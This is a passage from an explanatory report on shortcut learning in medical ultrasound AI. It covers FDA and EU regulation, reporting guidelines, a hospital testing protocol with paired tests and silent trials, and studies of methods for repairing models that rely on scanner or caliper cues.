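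The most relevant American document is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit for review. In it, the FDA comes close to describing shortcut learning, warning that models may rely on correlations with no plausible biological explanation and may make systematic errors in certain healthcare settings or with certain input devices. MedTech Dive reports one of the draft's examples, a model that has learned to recognise features of images from a particular scanner or clinic.

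The draft recommends that a product's labelling include:

- the compatible imaging devices and acceptable ways of acquiring the images;
- the sites that supplied the development and test data;
- accuracy for different groups of patients, geographic sites and types of equipment;
- confidence intervals for all accuracy figures;
- known limitations of the model.

It also recommends a subgroup breakdown at each operating point, the threshold at which the software flags a patient. The breakdown could reveal a shortcut that the AUC misses, such as one that raises every score from a particular scanner. According to Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient*, the test data should come from sites that supplied no training data, and manufacturers should plan the subgroup analysis in advance.

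A manufacturer could follow all these recommendations without running its model on the same image with and without calipers. The draft is also non-binding and was still marked "not for implementation" in July 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the FDA's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

Overall, policy is moving towards fewer rules before sale. Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software* reports that in January 2026 the FDA's commissioner spoke of eliminating at least half of the agency's software and digital-health guidance documents and stressed monitoring after sale. If the agency does this, hospitals will have to find more problems themselves. They can still use the draft's labelling list as questions for vendors.

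### European law and reporting guidelines

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to support their claims with a clinical evaluation and to keep monitoring a product after sale. It doesn't specifically require results for each scanner.

The EU's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems, which include medical devices that need an outside body's approval. Developers must examine their data for biases that could affect health or safety, and the data must suit the setting where the system will be used. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect it. A dataset audit would be a natural way to check for those biases, but the Act doesn't prescribe a test of whether the finished model uses a shortcut.

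Those duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products, such as medical devices, that already have their own safety laws.

Reporting guidelines tell researchers what to include in a paper. They don't bind vendors, though journals can enforce them. Four are relevant to ultrasound models:

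- TRIPOD+AI, for studies of prediction models, asks for results in key subgroups. It asks for differences between sites only if the researchers examined them.
- STARD-AI, for studies of diagnostic accuracy, asks how researchers collected and divided their data, and covers algorithmic bias and fairness.
- CONSORT-AI, for randomised trials, asks authors to describe any analysis of the AI's errors or explain why they did none.
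- DECIDE-AI, for early trials in live clinical use, asks for significant errors and malfunctions.

An error analysis can reveal a shortcut if the researchers break the errors down by a suspected cue. A list of 40 missed cancers is not much help by itself, but it is strong evidence of a shortcut if 35 of them were on unmarked images and only half of all the cancers were on such images.

### A protocol for hospitals

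The protocol below combines the methods in the preceding sections. No regulator has endorsed it, and nobody has tested whether hospitals that follow it choose better models.

| Step | Who can do it |
|---|---|
| 1. List the cues that could predict the diagnosis | The hospital, with its sonographers |
| 2. Decide how much a cue may change the results | The hospital |
| 3. Audit the training data, for example with G-AUDIT | The vendor, or an auditor with access to its data |
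| 4. Train cue-only models | The vendor on its training data; the hospital on its own images |
| 5. Measure saliency maps across a test set | Anyone with the model's weights; occlusion needs only the ability to run the software |
| 6. Run paired tests with control edits | The hospital, if the software accepts saved images |
| 7. Probe the model's features for the scanner | The vendor, or an auditor with access to the features |
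| 8. Run the model silently on new patients | The hospital |

A hospital can often complete steps 1, 2, 6 and 8 without the vendor's help, and these include the two most informative tests. A paired test measures whether a cue changes the model's output, and a silent trial measures the model's accuracy on the hospital's own patients. The audit, cue-only models, maps and probes mainly help decide which cues to test, so a vendor's refusal to share its data makes the search for shortcuts less efficient but doesn't prevent it.

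The list of cues should start from how the software will be used. If it will run during a live scan, calipers and typed labels come first, because they will usually be absent. If the hospital has two makes of scanner, the make comes next. Sonographers can often name cues an engineer would miss, such as a preset they use only for patients with a suspected clot.

Some software takes images directly from the scanner and returns only a final answer, which hides changes in the score that are too small to alter that answer. Before buying, the hospital should ask for a test mode that accepts saved images and shows the scores. If the software rejects edited images, operators can save each frame both before and after adding the calipers.

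#### Setting the limit in advance

A hospital should decide before testing how much loss in performance it will accept, based on what the errors would mean for patients. If it sees the results first, it may be tempted to call any loss acceptable. If 50 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, a loss of 3 percentage points in sensitivity means 1.5 more missed cases per 1,000 patients. That may be tolerable if a doctor reads every scan, but not if the software decides which scans doctors can skip.

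The entire confidence interval for the loss should lie below the limit. Suppose the limit is 3 points and the hospital removes the calipers from images of 200 diseased patients. Four correct answers become wrong and four wrong answers become correct, so the measured loss is zero. The 95% interval runs from −2.8 to 2.8 points, and the model passes. With 100 patients and two changes in each direction, the measured loss is still zero, but the interval runs from −3.9 to 3.9 points, so the hospital can't rule out an unacceptable loss and needs more images.

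The hospital should limit both the average loss in performance and the share of answers that change, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. The second limit should allow for changes that the control edit causes. The hospital should apply both limits to healthy patients too, since calipers might cause more false alarms without affecting sensitivity.

#### Running the model silently

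In a silent trial, the model analyses new patients' scans, but staff don't see its results. The hospital later compares those results with the final diagnoses. Hiding the results protects patients from the model's errors and prevents the model from influencing the diagnoses used to judge it.

During the trial, the software must receive images at the same point in the examination as it will in practice. If the hospital tests it overnight on archived images with calipers, but staff will later use it on live video, the trial could miss the most important shortcut. The results should also list the scanner and clinic for each image, and whether the image had marks.

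The trial has to last long enough to include enough diseased patients on each scanner. A hospital with 1,000 relevant scans a month, a disease rate of 5% and two equally busy scanners would need four months to get 100 diseased patients on each. If the model detected 85 of the 100 on one scanner, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would be 77% to 91%. For a model that predicts preterm birth, the hospital would also have to wait for the deliveries.

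### What to do if a model uses a shortcut

If a model fails one of these tests, the hospital can restrict its use, ask the vendor to retrain it, or reject it. The choice depends mainly on whether the hospital can control the cue.

Restricting where a model is used works best when the shortcut is the scanner. If a model adds points to every score from scanner X, using it only on that scanner stops the extra points from affecting how it ranks patients. The ranking then depends on whatever else the model has learned. That may be very little, so the hospital should first check that the AUC on scanner X alone is high enough. The hospital may also need to change the threshold, if the product allows it. It would need to test the model again after any scanner replacement, new probe or scanner software update.

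Restricting use works less well for calipers. A hospital could limit the model to marked images, but then a person must find the lesion before the model can help. This might be acceptable for a model that classifies lesions, but it would defeat the purpose of one meant to find them.

Retraining is the better choice if the model seems to have learned useful anatomy and the vendor has suitable data. The hospital usually can't retrain the model itself. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can seek advance authorisation for specified changes to its model. A retrained version could then reach hospitals without a separate FDA submission, so the purchase contract should require notice of every new version and enough time to repeat the tests.

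The hospital should reject the model if it fails on the patients the hospital wants to use it for, unless a practical restriction on its use would help. The hospital should also reject a model it can't test, unless a doctor will check every result independently. Even then, the doctor may come to trust the software too much.

### How well can developers repair a model?

Removing marks and swapping backgrounds, as in BackMix, are the best-tested fixes for shortcut learning in ultrasound. They can't remove a scanner's texture, because it also appears in the part of the image that shows the anatomy. One alternative is feature disentanglement, which tries to make the network represent the disease separately from the shortcut.

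Müller and Berens compared several versions of this method on handwritten digits, chest X-rays and retinal scans, but not on ultrasound. Their network reduced each image to four numbers. It predicted the disease from one pair, z₁, and the confounder from the other pair, z₂. Training minimised

classification error + λ × D(z₁, z₂),

where D measures how strongly the two pairs depend on each other and λ sets the weight of this penalty. One choice for D is distance correlation, which is 0 only if the pairs are statistically independent. Another is an estimate of their mutual information.

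Müller and Berens also tested rebalancing, which repeats the rarer combinations of disease and confounder until the two are no longer linked in the training data. For the X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the confounder was the patient's sex. For the retinal scans, the task was to detect drusen (small deposits under the retina), and the confounder was an artificial filter that imitated imaging noise.

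In the training data, 95% of images followed one pattern linking the disease to the confounder. The first two results columns show the AUC on test images, 95% of which broke that pattern. The last column shows another classifier's accuracy in identifying the patient's sex from z₁, the pair meant for the disease, on X-rays where sex and disease were unrelated. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Training method | AUC, fluid around the lungs | AUC, drusen | Sex identified from z₁ |
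|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Rebalancing and distance correlation | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% |

On the X-rays, rebalancing produced nearly all of the improvement. Adding distance correlation removed more information about sex from z₁ but barely changed the AUC, another sign that a model can encode a cue without relying on it much. On the retinal scans, combining the two methods had a clearer advantage over rebalancing alone, although the results for rebalancing alone varied a good deal between training runs. The mutual-information method did about as well as the combination but took 52 minutes to train on the X-rays, while the combination took 3.

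The conventionally trained X-ray network had an AUC of 0.79 both on the standard test set and on one where sex and disease were unrelated. Its AUC fell below chance only when the researchers reversed the link between sex and disease, so an ordinary test would have understated the problem. A developer who wants to know whether a repair worked should therefore include a test set with the link reversed.

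The repairs helped most when the link in the training data was very strong. For the digits, they brought no substantial gain until more than 85% of the images in one group followed the pattern. For the retinal scans, gains appeared at around 90% to 93%, while for the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. An ultrasound developer can't assume that a method that worked at 95% will also help when the link between scanner and disease is moderate.

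All these methods require a record of the confounder for each training image. They also depend on the developer knowing which confounder to remove. The study dealt with only one confounder at a time.

#### Limiting a model to the anatomy

A developer can instead design a model that never receives most of the irrelevant pixels. *Anatomically Constrained Transformers for Echocardiogram Analysis* (Thorley, Chartsias and colleagues, 2025) describes ViACT, a heart ultrasound model designed this way. Another network first marks 84 points on the heart muscle in each video frame. ViACT then receives only a small image patch around each point and the point's position.

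The researchers trained ViACT to detect cardiac amyloidosis, a buildup of abnormal protein in the heart, using videos of 1,959 patients, of whom 439 had the disease. They held back 293 patients for testing. Average accuracy over 50 training runs was 81.8% for ViACT and 80.3% for the best of the models that processed whole frames. Labeling every patient as disease-free would have been right about 78% of the time, so neither figure is impressive. On a second task, estimating ejection fraction, ViACT's average error was 7.39 points, compared with 7.42 to 7.47 for the other models.

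Thorley and colleagues say the design guarantees that a prediction depends on the heart muscle, but it guarantees only that the pixels come from there. Those pixels also contain the scanner's texture, and simply discarding texture would be a mistake because sparkling muscle can be a sign of amyloidosis. A shortcut could also influence the network that places the points, although the researchers note that a person could check the points.

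The experiment doesn't show that the design removed a shortcut. The researchers had already deleted everything outside the sector from all the images, so the competing models had no background text to exploit. The training and test patients also came from the same private collection, so the results don't show how the model would perform on a new hospital's scanners. Ultromics funded the work and employed three of the authors.

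#### Why a repaired model needs new tests

Removing one shortcut can lead a model to use another, as happened with the knee X-rays. Müller and Berens cite the same warning from a study of COVID-19 detection in chest X-rays. An ultrasound model that can no longer use calipers might use the zoom instead, because operators often enlarge a lesion before measuring it. A second test with calipers alone would show that the repair had worked but would miss the model's new reliance on zoom.

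Preprocessing meant to remove a shortcut can also create one. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* reports that removing everything except the brain from the image improved the network's accuracy, but also made it rely more on brain volume. Blacking out everything outside an ultrasound sector could similarly lead a model to use the sector's outline, which reveals the probe and depth setting.

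A repaired model should therefore go through the whole protocol again on images from new patients, including the tests the earlier version passed. If the developer tries ten repairs and keeps the one that does best on a particular test set, some of its success on that set will be luck.

### Objections to testing

A small hospital may have no one who can edit images, train networks or calculate confidence intervals. But vendors can run the audit, train the cue-only models and run the probes once for all their customers. Hospitals with the same scanner model and software version can also share paired tests, though they can't share everything, because they may use different presets or mark their images differently. A small hospital could rely on shared results for the scanner and limit its own work to a short silent trial.

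Vendors may not know which scanner or preset produced each training image, especially if they used public datasets. Software can recover some of this information. BUSClean, the breast ultrasound software of Bunnell and colleagues, flags images with certain artefacts, removes some of them, and extracts metadata from the image itself. It can't recover text that was cropped out. A hospital's own scans usually have the scanner model in their file headers, so gaps in the vendor's records don't prevent a local test. If a vendor can't show that its model works on a particular scanner, the hospital should treat that scanner as untested.

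The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that poorly designed regulation could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber's members include device manufacturers, and its letter concerns generative AI, but the argument also applies to ultrasound models. Four months of silent testing harms patients if the model would have found cancers that doctors missed.

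The length of the trial should depend on what the software will do. If it only suggests which scans a doctor should read first, a few weeks of testing and then close monitoring may be enough. If it will rule out disease without a doctor's review, the hospital should wait until the trial has included enough patients with the disease on every scanner. The decision to adopt should also depend on the alternative to the model. A clinic with no trained sonographer might reasonably accept a model that works less well on unmarked images, as long as it still does better on them than the clinic's staff do without it.
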